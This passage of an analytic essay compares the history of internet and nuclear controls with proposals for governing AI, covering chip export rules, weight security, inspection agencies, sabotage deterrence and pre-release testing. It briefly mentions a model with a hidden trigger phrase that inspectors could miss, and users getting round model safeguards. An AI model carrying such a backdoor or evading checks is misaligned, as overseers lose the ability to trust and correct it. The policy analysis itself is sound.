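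The internet began in 1969 as Arpanet, an experimental network funded by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Arpanet tested packet switching, which breaks a message into small pieces, sends them over shared lines and reassembles them at the other end. In the 1970s DARPA supported a common set of rules, the internet protocols, that let separate networks exchange messages. According to the GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), the number of connected networks grew from just over 50 in late 1983 to more than 500 by the end of 1988. About half a million people used them, mainly researchers sending email.

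Nobody managed the whole network. DARPA left security to the universities and agencies that owned the computers because it thought they knew best how much security they needed. A DARPA official told the GAO that this decentralisation had given the internet the flexibility to grow. He was probably right, since a network that vetted every new member would have spread much more slowly. But decentralisation also left nobody responsible for security problems that affected every user. In the early 1990s the US government allowed commercial traffic, and the World Wide Web made the network easy for the public to use. Businesses and households then joined a system built for colleagues who mostly trusted one another.

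### The Morris worm

The first large attack came from one of those colleagues. In autumn 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. He wanted to show how weak the network's security was. On 2 November he released the worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide that it came from Cornell.

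The worm exploited flaws in two common programs, one that delivered email and one that looked up information about users. It also guessed passwords and used a feature that let people move between trusted computers without typing one.

Morris meant his worm to spread unnoticed. According to the appeal ruling in *United States v. Morris* (Second Circuit, 1991), the worm checked whether each new computer already had a copy and normally didn't install another if it did. Morris worried that programmers would protect their machines by faking a "yes", so he made the worm install itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer. The checks happened far more often than he expected. A computer that answered "yes" 70 times would end up with ten extra copies, all using its processor and looking for more machines to enter.

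The first reports of the worm came in at nine that evening, and by early morning thousands of computers had slowed down or crashed. Morris and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. University programmers published fixes within two days.

The FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018) gives the usual estimate that the worm hit 6,000 of about 60,000 connected computers, or 10 per cent, within 24 hours. The GAO traced that figure to MIT, which thought the worm had infected a tenth of its own machines. Somebody then applied that share to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users across the network estimated 1,000 to 3,000 machines, or roughly 2 to 5 per cent. His estimate seems better, because other sites had different computers from MIT's. He put the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million,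 a wide range that reflects how little anyone knew. The worm destroyed no files, although experts thought it could have done so with a few changes to the program.

A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. He appealed, arguing that he had not intended to cause damage, but the Second Circuit held that the government had to prove only that he intended to enter the computers without permission. The rule was sensible because an experiment meant to be harmless could do as much damage to the network as sabotage. It also meant that American law covered reckless attackers as well as malicious ones, although the police still had to identify them.

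In mid-November 1988, about two weeks after the attack, DARPA founded the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. It had a staff of five and more than 100 specialists on call. Its job was to collect reports of flaws and pass on fixes, because during the attack many sites had not known whom to tell or which advice to trust. It could not order anyone to do anything. Governments and companies in many countries later set up similar teams.

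Patches, the small changes to a program that repair a flaw, were sometimes slow to arrive. The GAO found that a month after the worm, several suppliers still had no patch for its targets. One company said it had to prepare about 12 versions of each patch for its different machines. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw is. In October 1988 the University of California, Berkeley, sent out a patch for a file-transfer program. Over the next two months intruders used the same flaw to enter the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, through machines whose manufacturer had not yet released a patch. They reached no classified systems.

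### The encryption dispute

In the 1990s the US government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading before it caused harm. Strong encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government feared that foreign armies, criminals and terrorists would use it to hide from American intelligence and the police.

A code's strength depends partly on the length of its key. A key of *n* bits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. At a billion guesses a second, a computer would need 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key, a little over two years for 56 bits, and about 10<sup>22</sup> years for 128 bits. American export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon and generally let companies sell only 40-bit products abroad. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the export version of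 the Netscape browser in eight days, using spare computer time at French research institutes.

By then anyone abroad could get much better encryption for free. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had written an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) and given it away. Someone put it on the internet, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years for exporting a weapon without a licence, then dropped the case. Meanwhile MIT Press published the program's code as a book, which the rules allowed Americans to export. The State Department likewise let the engineer Philip Karn export a textbook containing encryption code, but not the code on a disk.

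The government also tried to influence how encryption was designed instead of banning it. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but keep a way in for the police. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it until investigators had legal authority to listen. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could make the chip encrypt calls while sending the police useless data. Hardly anyone outside the government bought a Clipper telephone. The scheme was voluntary, so criminals could buy something else, and foreign customers had no reason to want a telephone that the US government could tap.

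Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, also challenged the export rules in court. He argued that computer code was speech and that the government couldn't require a licence to publish it. A federal judge agreed in 1996, as did a panel of appeal judges in 1999. The appeal court then withdrew the panel's decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000, before the rehearing took place.

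The rules failed mainly because a published program is easy to copy. Nuclear exporters could withhold a centrifuge part from a particular buyer, but nobody could withhold a file that was already on computers in other countries. The same is true of an open-weight model today. Foreign programmers also wrote their own encryption. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies complained that they were losing sales to these products, and they also needed encryption to take credit card payments online.

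Because of the controls, many companies that didn't want to make two versions of a product sold one with weak encryption or none, and ordinary users went without strong protection for several years. The controls therefore worked fairly well on large companies with something to lose, but did very little to stop a determined individual from getting PGP. They also created a security problem that nobody had planned for. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys of the 1990s, and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

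The officials who wanted the rules were right that encryption would make some investigations harder, and police still complain about it. But weaker encryption would have exposed bank customers and dissidents.

### Islamic State on Twitter

Nobody could remove PGP from the internet, but social media companies own their platforms and can remove users. For years they did little about terrorists. In 2014 the Islamic State used Twitter to recruit supporters and to circulate videos of its members beheading hostages.

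*The ISIS Twitter Census* (Berger and Morgan, 2015), commissioned by Google's think tank Google Ideas, estimated how many Twitter accounts belonged to ISIS supporters in the autumn of 2014. The researchers started with known supporters and followed their connections to other accounts. They collected full data on nearly 50,000 accounts and judged that at least 30,000 belonged to supporters. They also collected partial data on another 1.9 million accounts, which they thought included at least 16,000 more. This gave a minimum of 46,000. They put the maximum at about 70,000 in one place and 90,000 in another, but believed the lower figures were closer to the truth.

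Many supporters kept several accounts, so there were fewer supporters than accounts. Much of the group's success came from 500 to 2,000 very active accounts, which posted in rapid bursts.

Twitter began suspending large numbers of the accounts in September 2014, just as the researchers started collecting data. At about that time, 40,000 or more tweets a day used the group's Arabic name as a hashtag. By February 2015 the figure was under 5,000 on a typical day, and many of those tweets came from opponents. Supporters called the suspensions "devastating" in their own strategy documents.

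This is good evidence that removals hurt the group, but it doesn't show how much. Berger and Morgan had no data from before the suspensions and no similar network that Twitter had left alone. Supporters may also have switched to other hashtags. Only 3.4 per cent of the 20,000 accounts they studied most closely disappeared between the autumn and January, which seems too few to explain so large a fall. The mismatch may be because Twitter tended to suspend the busiest accounts and had already removed many before the count began.

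English-speaking Islamic State supporters on Twitter replaced accounts that disappeared, but their network stopped growing. Berger and Perez (2016), in *The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter*, studied them between June and October 2015 to test critics' argument that suspended users would simply open new accounts. They used a list of about 1,000 accounts that a supporter had compiled to help others find one another. On average, 1.8 per cent of the listed accounts disappeared each day during the main period of monitoring. At that rate, about 42 per cent would be gone in 30 days without replacements.

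The researchers also tracked four users who kept returning after suspension. All four lost followers and posted less, and two failed to recover even when Twitter didn't suspend them for several days. The sample is very small, and the researchers chose the users Twitter had suspended most often. Still, the result counters the critics' main point, because a new account starts without the old one's followers.

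Twitter said in August 2016 that it had suspended 360,000 accounts for promoting terrorism since the middle of 2015. That December, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share a database of "hashes", fingerprints that a computer calculates from an image or video. When one company identifies a piece of terrorist propaganda, the others can use the hash to find copies without anyone watching it again. The system works only on known material, and people can defeat it by altering a video enough to change the fingerprint. After a gunman broadcast his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours. It blocked 1.2 million of them during upload, so about 300,000 were posted before Facebook removed them.

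Removing accounts had drawbacks too. Berger and Morgan warned that the remaining supporters talked mostly to one another, which might speed up their radicalisation and cut them off from people who could change their minds. Many supporters moved to the messaging service Telegram, where fewer outsiders would come across them. According to Berger and Perez, supporters kept trying to return to Twitter and Facebook because they considered both essential for recruitment. Neither study measured whether removals prevented any attacks, and several of the group's deadliest attacks in Europe came after the suspensions began.

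### WannaCry

People can use a dangerous program without having helped to make it. A worm called WannaCry began spreading on 12 May 2017 and reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within a few days. It encrypted each computer's files and demanded $300 in Bitcoin to unlock them.

WannaCry spread so fast because it used EternalBlue, a tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency had reportedly used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, apparently after the NSA realised it had lost the tool and warned the company. A month later an anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online. In December the American and British governments blamed WannaCry on North Korea, which denied responsibility.

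In England the WannaCry worm disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for the National Health Service (NHS), according to the National Audit Office, and forced staff to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped most of the spread almost by accident. He noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address, which he registered for about $10. The worm was written to shut down if it got a reply from that address. Its makers collected only about $140,000 in ransom.

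Microsoft's patch protected anyone who had installed it, and it had been available for 59 days. The GAO had described the same failure to install available patches in 1989, and the reasons had changed little. Hospitals had old machines, too few technicians, and equipment that might stop working after an update.

The Shadow Brokers leak gave everyone a hacking tool that already worked, whereas A.Q. Khan's customers needed factories and years of work to use his centrifuge designs. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of American cruise missiles, which understates the problem because a missile can be fired only once and the tool could be reused. In June 2017 Russian military hackers used the tool in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, by an American government estimate.

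Whether the NSA should have told Microsoft about the Windows flaw sooner is a hard question. An agency that reports every flaw it finds loses much of its ability to spy on hostile governments, and an attacker may still find another flaw. But earlier disclosure would have given Windows users years to install the patch instead of two months. Hospitals all over the world depended on Windows, and keeping the flaw secret for five years exposed them and other users to a very large risk.

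### China's filtering

Some governments used the internet to control their own people. The Chinese government succeeded in controlling the internet, which President Clinton joked in 2000 was like trying to nail jelly to a wall, and it did so years before it used AI for surveillance.

The Chinese government censors the internet by controlling the few points where Chinese networks connect to the rest of the world. Equipment at these points, often called the Great Firewall, gives false addresses for banned websites, blocks traffic to them and breaks connections that contain banned terms. Google, Facebook, YouTube and many foreign newspapers are unavailable without software that gets around the blocks. Inside the country, the government holds internet companies responsible for what their users post, so the companies employ large numbers of people to delete banned posts.

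In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested how much the filter matters. They gave free software to bypass it to randomly chosen students at universities in Beijing and followed about 1,800 students for 18 months. Nearly half of those who received the software never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites. The researchers then paid some students to answer quiz questions about articles in the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. These students kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped, and they became more critical of the government and less optimistic about the economy.

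The filter keeps out information that would change people's minds, but it works partly because most people don't look for it. A determined student can get round the filter fairly easily, much as a determined programmer could get PGP. The students told their roommates only a little of what they learned. The study covered young people at good universities, so the results may differ for the rest of the population.

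### Cybercrime treaties

National laws such as the one used to convict Morris are of limited use against an attacker abroad. The Council of Europe, a European organisation separate from the European Union, opened the first cybercrime treaty for signature in Budapest in 2001. Members of the Budapest Convention must outlaw acts such as hacking and computer fraud, preserve electronic evidence for one another and run a 24-hour contact point. About 80 countries have joined, including the United States but not Russia or China.

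Russia pressed instead for a treaty through the United Nations, and the General Assembly adopted one in December 2024. CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi* reports that 72 countries signed it at a ceremony in October 2025. The treaty sets rules for sharing electronic evidence, lists offences that members must punish and creates its own round-the-clock network. Countries have until 31 December 2026 to sign, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime.

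The UN Convention against Cybercrime is not yet in force. It needs 40 ratifications, and Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted only three in early December, along with 96 signatories. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam in its entry *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Qatar exempted itself from the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent, saying they conflicted with Islamic law and its own legislation. The United States has not signed. After the signing ceremony in Hanoi, the State Department told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that it was still reviewing the treaty.

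Critics fear that governments will use the treaty against their opponents. Members must help one another gather evidence on any "serious" crime, defined as one that carries a sentence of at least four years. The American free-speech group FIRE points out in *Countries are hiding censorship in 'cybercrime' bills* that many countries punish political speech that severely, and that others could lengthen their sentences to meet the threshold. A government may also ask for its request to be kept secret. FIRE cites a 2026 Malaysian bill as an example of where national laws are heading. The bill sets sentences of up to seven years for some misleading computer-generated content, and might be used against satire.

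The treaty allows a country to refuse a request if it has good reason to think the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions. This protects people only in countries whose officials are willing to refuse, so it does not help a dissident who has fled from one repressive state to another.

A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate a protocol (an additional agreement) that would add new offences to the UN Cybercrime Convention. According to Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, China wants to outlaw the deliberate spreading of false information with AI. Russia wants a longer list of offences, including the criminal use of AI, extremism and offences concerning historical content. Governments have not yet agreed on the rules for their meetings, mainly because they disagree about how far outside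 groups may take part.

Both treaties target criminals whom governments want to catch. North Korea and Russia signed the UN treaty on the first day, but neither is likely to hand over hackers who work for its own government.

### The cyberterrorism that mostly did not come

In 1991 the US National Research Council warned in *Computers at Risk* that terrorists might soon "do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". In 2012 Leon Panetta, the US defence secretary, spoke of a coming "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which attackers would derail trains or shut down the power grid. Both warnings were reasonable at the time, and governments spent heavily because of such fears.

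No terrorist group is known to have killed anyone with a cyberattack alone. The Islamic State's supporters defaced websites and published lists of people to kill. In 2015 Ardit Ferizi, a hacker from Kosovo, stole the details of about 1,300 American soldiers and officials for one of these lists. Criminals and governments have done far more damage. Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for several hours in December 2015. In 2025 a London hospital trust said that a criminal cyberattack on its blood-testing provider had contributed to a patient's death.

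One explanation is that terrorists lack the skill. Making a power station fail is much harder than breaking into an office computer, because it takes knowledge of the station's particular equipment and often months of preparation. *The internet worm*, a report in NASA's archive on the Morris attack, similarly pointed out that Morris had attacked an open research network, so his success was little evidence that closed networks running critical operations were vulnerable.

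Maura Conway, a terrorism researcher, gave another explanation in *Against Cyberterrorism* (2011). She argued that terrorists want frightening pictures and clear credit for an attack, and a computer failure gives them neither. Engineers may take days to work out whether a blackout was an attack or an accident, whereas a car bomb is immediately recognizable as an attack. Police and intelligence agencies may also have helped prevent terrorist cyberattacks. An American drone killed Junaid Hussain, the Islamic State's best-known hacker, in 2015.

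Conway's explanation fits the record better than lack of skill alone. If skill were the only obstacle, a group as rich as the Islamic State could have tried harder to hire it. The attacks in Ukraine also suggest that even skilled government hackers find it hard to kill people with cyberattacks, because engineers can often restore power by hand. The two explanations lead to different forecasts about AI that can find and exploit flaws. Such AI would give terrorists skills they now lack, but if Conway is right, many would still prefer bombs to cyberattacks.

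## Which nuclear and internet checks could work for AI

Nuclear controls rely mainly on guarding a rare material. The internet has no such material, so its defenders mostly repair flaws, remove accounts and prosecute attackers. AI resembles both, because training a leading model takes equipment that few people can get, but anyone who has the finished weights can copy them.

| | Nuclear technology | The internet | AI |
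|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None | Advanced chips for training a leading model; almost nothing for altering one |
| Ease of copying | Every bomb needs new material | Programs copy freely | Weights copy freely |
| Visibility of a programme | Fairly high, though some states have hidden plants | Very low | High for the largest training runs, very low for fine-tuning |
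| Who owns the technology | Governments and companies they license | Mostly private companies | A few companies; anyone, for open-weight models |
| Harm from a single use | Can destroy a city | Usually small; billions of dollars at worst | Usually small so far; could be very large if AI helps to make a pathogen |
| Strength of defence | Very weak | Good where people install patches | Fairly good for software, weak for disease and surveillance |

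Most of the leading AI chips come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A few governments could therefore restrict the supply, but this would mainly affect training. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model takes about three chip-hours, and no government could stop every would-be attacker from getting three hours on a chip. The finished model is also easy to pass on, since at two bytes per weight it takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

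A large training run is hard to hide. A run of 350 million chip-hours would take about 160,000 H100 chips three months. Each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the site would draw more than 200 megawatts, as much as a small city. Electricity companies and analysts of satellite images would notice the site, though they couldn't tell whether the model was for medicine or for hacking. The fine-tuning job would use about 4 kilowatt-hours, less than most homes use in a day.

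Governments built the first nuclear weapons and could keep the work secret by law. Private companies own most of the leading AI models and sell access to them, so governments often depend on these companies to learn what the models can do and who is misusing them.

The last two rows vary with the kind of harm. One fraudulent letter does little damage, while a pathogen could kill millions, if AI can really help an attacker make one. Surveillance fits the table badly, because a system like the one in Xinjiang harms people continuously for years. Targets also differ in how well they can defend themselves, since a company can patch its software but a dissident in Mali can't patch the national phone network.

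### The argument over the nuclear comparison

In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), an early systematic comparison for Harvard's Belfer Center, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan examined how the US government had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology. They considered each technology's destructive power, cost and complexity, how far its civilian and military uses overlapped, and how hard it was to monitor. They expected AI to combine many of the features that had made the earlier technologies difficult to manage. They concluded that when governments can't avoid an arms race, they can sometimes still manage it.

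In 2017, Allen and Chan thought AI might turn out to be cheap for an attacker. Altering an existing model is cheap, but leading models have so far become so expensive to train that, in cost, AI looks more like a nuclear programme than it did then.

Other writers think the comparison does more harm than good. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis, of the London think tank Chatham House, argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) that nuclear controls depend on physical materials that inspectors can define and measure, and that AI has no equivalent. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to nonproliferation itself. They argued that the knowledge needed to build capable models has already spread too far to contain, and that trying to contain it would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one failure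 could affect everybody. They would rather make society better at withstanding attacks, whichever model the attacker uses.

Their argument is strong for models that people can already download, but weaker for leading models, because controls can be useful even if some people get around them. For example, the Khan network got around the nuclear rules to supply Libya with centrifuge parts, but Libya never built a bomb.

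Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism, argues in *Power to the People* (2020) that nuclear weapons are a poor guide to what terrorists will use, because governments developed them in secret. Terrorists have usually adopted inventions that were sold openly. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for mining and construction, and within two decades anarchists and Irish nationalists were using it to bomb cities. The Soviet Union gave the design of the Kalashnikov rifle to its allies, whose factories helped produce tens of millions of them. Cronin argues that terrorists favour weapons that are cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, and no longer the most advanced.

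Cronin's comparison with dynamite fits Boko Haram's use of chatbots, and the small altered models on Hugging Face, much better than any nuclear comparison does. It also suggests a less frightening future, in which more people can carry out attacks but each attack does limited damage. But dynamite could never kill a million people at once, so the comparison will badly understate the danger if AI enables amateurs to make a pandemic virus.

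### Treating chips like fissile material

The most detailed plan for applying nuclear controls to AI comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. It proposes that governments treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer, owners would report every resale, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there.

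Chips could also report their location. A trusted computer at a known place would send the chip a signal and time the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres away. A chip that was in the wrong country, or didn't receive its regular digital permit, would stop working.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though it allows limited sales of the older H200 under licence. According to Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026), an American indictment describes how smugglers got around the rules by using hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real servers to dummies, then shipping the real ones to China.

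Other Chinese companies did not need to smuggle chips. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) explains that the controls covered shipments, so a company that could not buy the best chips could still rent them in a Southeast Asian data centre. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips rented abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026.

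On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to send chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will give companies from China, Russia, Iran and other listed countries more than a set amount of computing power. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for American companies that report how they use them.

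In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation called the rule a major step but said that everything would depend on enforcement. He also said that the White House had identified Thailand as the host of the servers on which Moonshot trained Kimi K3. Moonshot then published K3's weights, so a gap in a policy meant to restrain one government made a powerful model available to everybody, including people who could never have rented those servers.

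Chip controls can slow down a state that wants to train leading models, and they may delay the open-weight models that its companies publish. That delay is the main way the controls can affect terrorists, who don't need many chips themselves. The controls do little to stop a state from running a police database like the one in Xinjiang, which needs far less compute.

The comparison with uranium also has a weakness that better enforcement can't fix, because the compute needed for a model of any given ability keeps falling. Physics determines how much uranium a bomb needs, so 25 kilograms will matter as much in 2050 as it does now. A compute limit that keeps a dangerous ability out of reach this year may not do so in three years, and a government that keeps lowering the limit will eventually have to track ordinary computers. Supporters can reply that the delay is still worthwhile because it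 gives companies time to repair software and prepare other defences. Chips also go out of date within several years, whereas stolen plutonium remains usable for thousands.

### Protecting the weights from theft

Keeping chips from an attacker achieves little if he can steal a finished model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to steal one, including hacking the servers, bribing an employee and breaking into the building. It sets out five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable governments.

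Hendrycks and his co-authors think the highest level of security is unrealistic for a commercial company. Reaching it would take years, and companies would lose many of their staff, because at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese citizens and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Hendrycks and his colleagues therefore recommend enough security to stop criminals, terrorists and disaffected employees from stealing or leaking a model's weights. Companies would give only people who need the weights access to them, watch for insiders who might leak them, and work with the government to vet new staff.

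Preventing the theft of AI models is a sensible aim, but it works only until someone publishes a similar model. The best open-weight models are about four to eight months behind the best closed ones, depending on the tests, so a terrorist who fails to steal a closed model can wait for a similar open one. That delay may still give companies time to fix many of the software flaws that the closed model can find.

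For biology, where a few months achieve much less, the same paper proposes an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. It treats publication as a greater concern than theft by a rival superpower, because a superpower is much less likely to release a plague. The ban would be hard to apply, since evaluators would have to judge from test scores whether a model is that capable. Developers and governments would also have to accept the result before release, because published weights can't be recalled.

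### An inspection agency for AI

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an agency modelled on the IAEA. It would inspect and test any project above a certain level of capability or compute, and leave smaller ones alone.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how the inspections might work. Each advanced chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights it was training. The developer would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would check whether the fingerprints on a sample of chips matched that record.

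Checking a fairly small sample of chips could be enough to detect a hidden project. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and uses 2,000 of them for such a project. Each chip that inspectors pick at random has a 98 per cent chance of not being one of the 2,000. If they check 150, the chance of missing the project is 0.98<sup>150</sup>, or about 5 per cent. But this works only if the inspectors know about all 100,000 chips and nobody can forge the fingerprints, so an agency would first need something like the chip registry that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes.

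Inspectors would find it much harder to judge what a model is for. The IAEA can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and a high reading is suspicious in itself. No such measurement exists for a model's weights. Inspectors could also miss a hidden trigger phrase like the one in Betley and colleagues' model. An agency could therefore enforce a limit on the size of training runs more easily than a ban on malicious ones. Such a limit would restrain governments and large companies that agreed to inspection, but inspectors would never see somebody fine-tuning a model at home.

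Governments would also have to agree to it. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the failure of the Baruch Plan for lessons about AI. They found that fear of atomic war won broad support for a radical plan, even among people who normally had little faith in international bodies, but that some of this support was shallow or cynical. Secrecy probably made agreement harder, and officials mostly improvised.

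This shows that governments will consider ideas that seemed absurd a few years earlier, but they can be slow to act on them. The IAEA opened 11 years after Baruch's speech, with far weaker powers than he had wanted, and by then the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb. If an AI agency took that long, developers would already have released many generations of open-weight models.

### The threat of sabotage

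*Superintelligence Strategy* is best known for a proposal that needs no agency. It argues that the great powers already restrain one another through what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country seemed close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, or AI that it might lose control of, its rivals would sabotage the project, and knowing this would stop any country from trying. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

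Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses, starting with spying and then hidden sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, then missile strikes, and finally wider hostilities. They think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary, but in case they are wrong, they want countries to build large data centres far from cities.

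In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted that the threat would be as credible or stable as nuclear deterrence. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals may be unable to tell how close a project is to becoming dangerous, so they might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

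Under mutual assured destruction, a government responds to an attack that everybody can see, but to stop an AI project it must act on a guess about somebody else's software. The closer nuclear precedent is the bombing of unfinished programmes in Iraq and Iran, which had mixed results. An AI project could keep copies of its weights elsewhere, so an attack after training might destroy the building and leave the model intact.

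The paper proposes making projects easier to observe. Countries could allow inspections, and an AI system could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the project broke the rules, which would protect its secrets. That might reduce mistakes, but no such system exists yet. Countries would also have to negotiate its use, so MAIM would depend on much of the cooperation it was meant to make unnecessary.

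Sabotage could at most deter a state that is trying to build the most powerful AI. Its proponents accept that it can't deter terrorists and that other means are needed to keep AI from them. It also wouldn't help people whose own government watches them, since no foreign power is likely to risk a war over a case-management system in Iran.

### Tests before release

Developers and governments can also look for dangerous abilities before the public gets a model. Under the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, American developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. This part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

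Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves medicines. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the signing of a nearly identical draft of the order in May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others lobbied against it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration finished the testing framework in August. The administration then kept the framework secret.

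Testing could stop terrorists and criminals from getting dangerous help through a company's own service, if the company fixes what the testers find. It doesn't restrain a foreign government that trains its own models. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a report that the vetting would cover only the best American models and leave out cheaper ones. Another limit is that the formal test is about hacking, while much of the public worry is about biology.

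The secrecy has drawn the most criticism. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, and recommends that federally funded research centres check its work. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the tests may need to stay secret, but wants the government to publish the thresholds that trigger a review. She cites the old encryption rules, which openly stated the permitted key length. Companies could plan around a published limit, though the encryption rules still failed.

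The government has stronger powers than the order suggests. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned that users could get round the safeguards. Anthropic said the weakness was minor and that other models shared it.

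The Commerce Department lifted the ban on 30 June. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and to tell the government about malicious activity. The article also quotes Sam Altman, who accepted extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

In this episode, the government could get two closed models withdrawn almost at once, which it could never have done with an open-weight model, but every legitimate customer also lost access.

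### Identity checks for rented computing

Most people who want to train a large model have to rent the thousands of chips they need. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies check these customers as banks check people who open accounts. The companies would verify who is renting very large amounts of compute, keep records and report suspicious cases.

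Such a check might catch a rich group without a state behind it. Aum Shinrikyo could have afforded to rent 2,000 chips for three months, but it would have had to give a name and a reason. It might have lied, since it used front companies to buy chemicals, so the check's effectiveness depends on the provider's willingness to find out who really owns the customer. States with their own data centres could easily avoid the check.

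The November chip rule introduces a version of this check by requiring data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers. Its licence requirement starts at roughly the computing power of 750 H100 chips. With that many, a company would need about eight months to train the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier, and more than 50 years for the largest training run. The threshold therefore gets in the way of a leading Chinese laboratory, but a patient customer could still train a useful model without crossing it.

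Lowering the threshold would catch more people but greatly reduce privacy. Universities, hospitals and small companies rent chips every day, and a limit low enough to reveal a three-hour fine-tuning job would require providers to investigate nearly all of them. The Russian team that trained an image classifier for attack drones also rented its computing power. An identity check might have helped if the provider had been in a country willing to refuse the team, but the amount of compute would hardly have stood out.

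### Repair, warnings and prosecution

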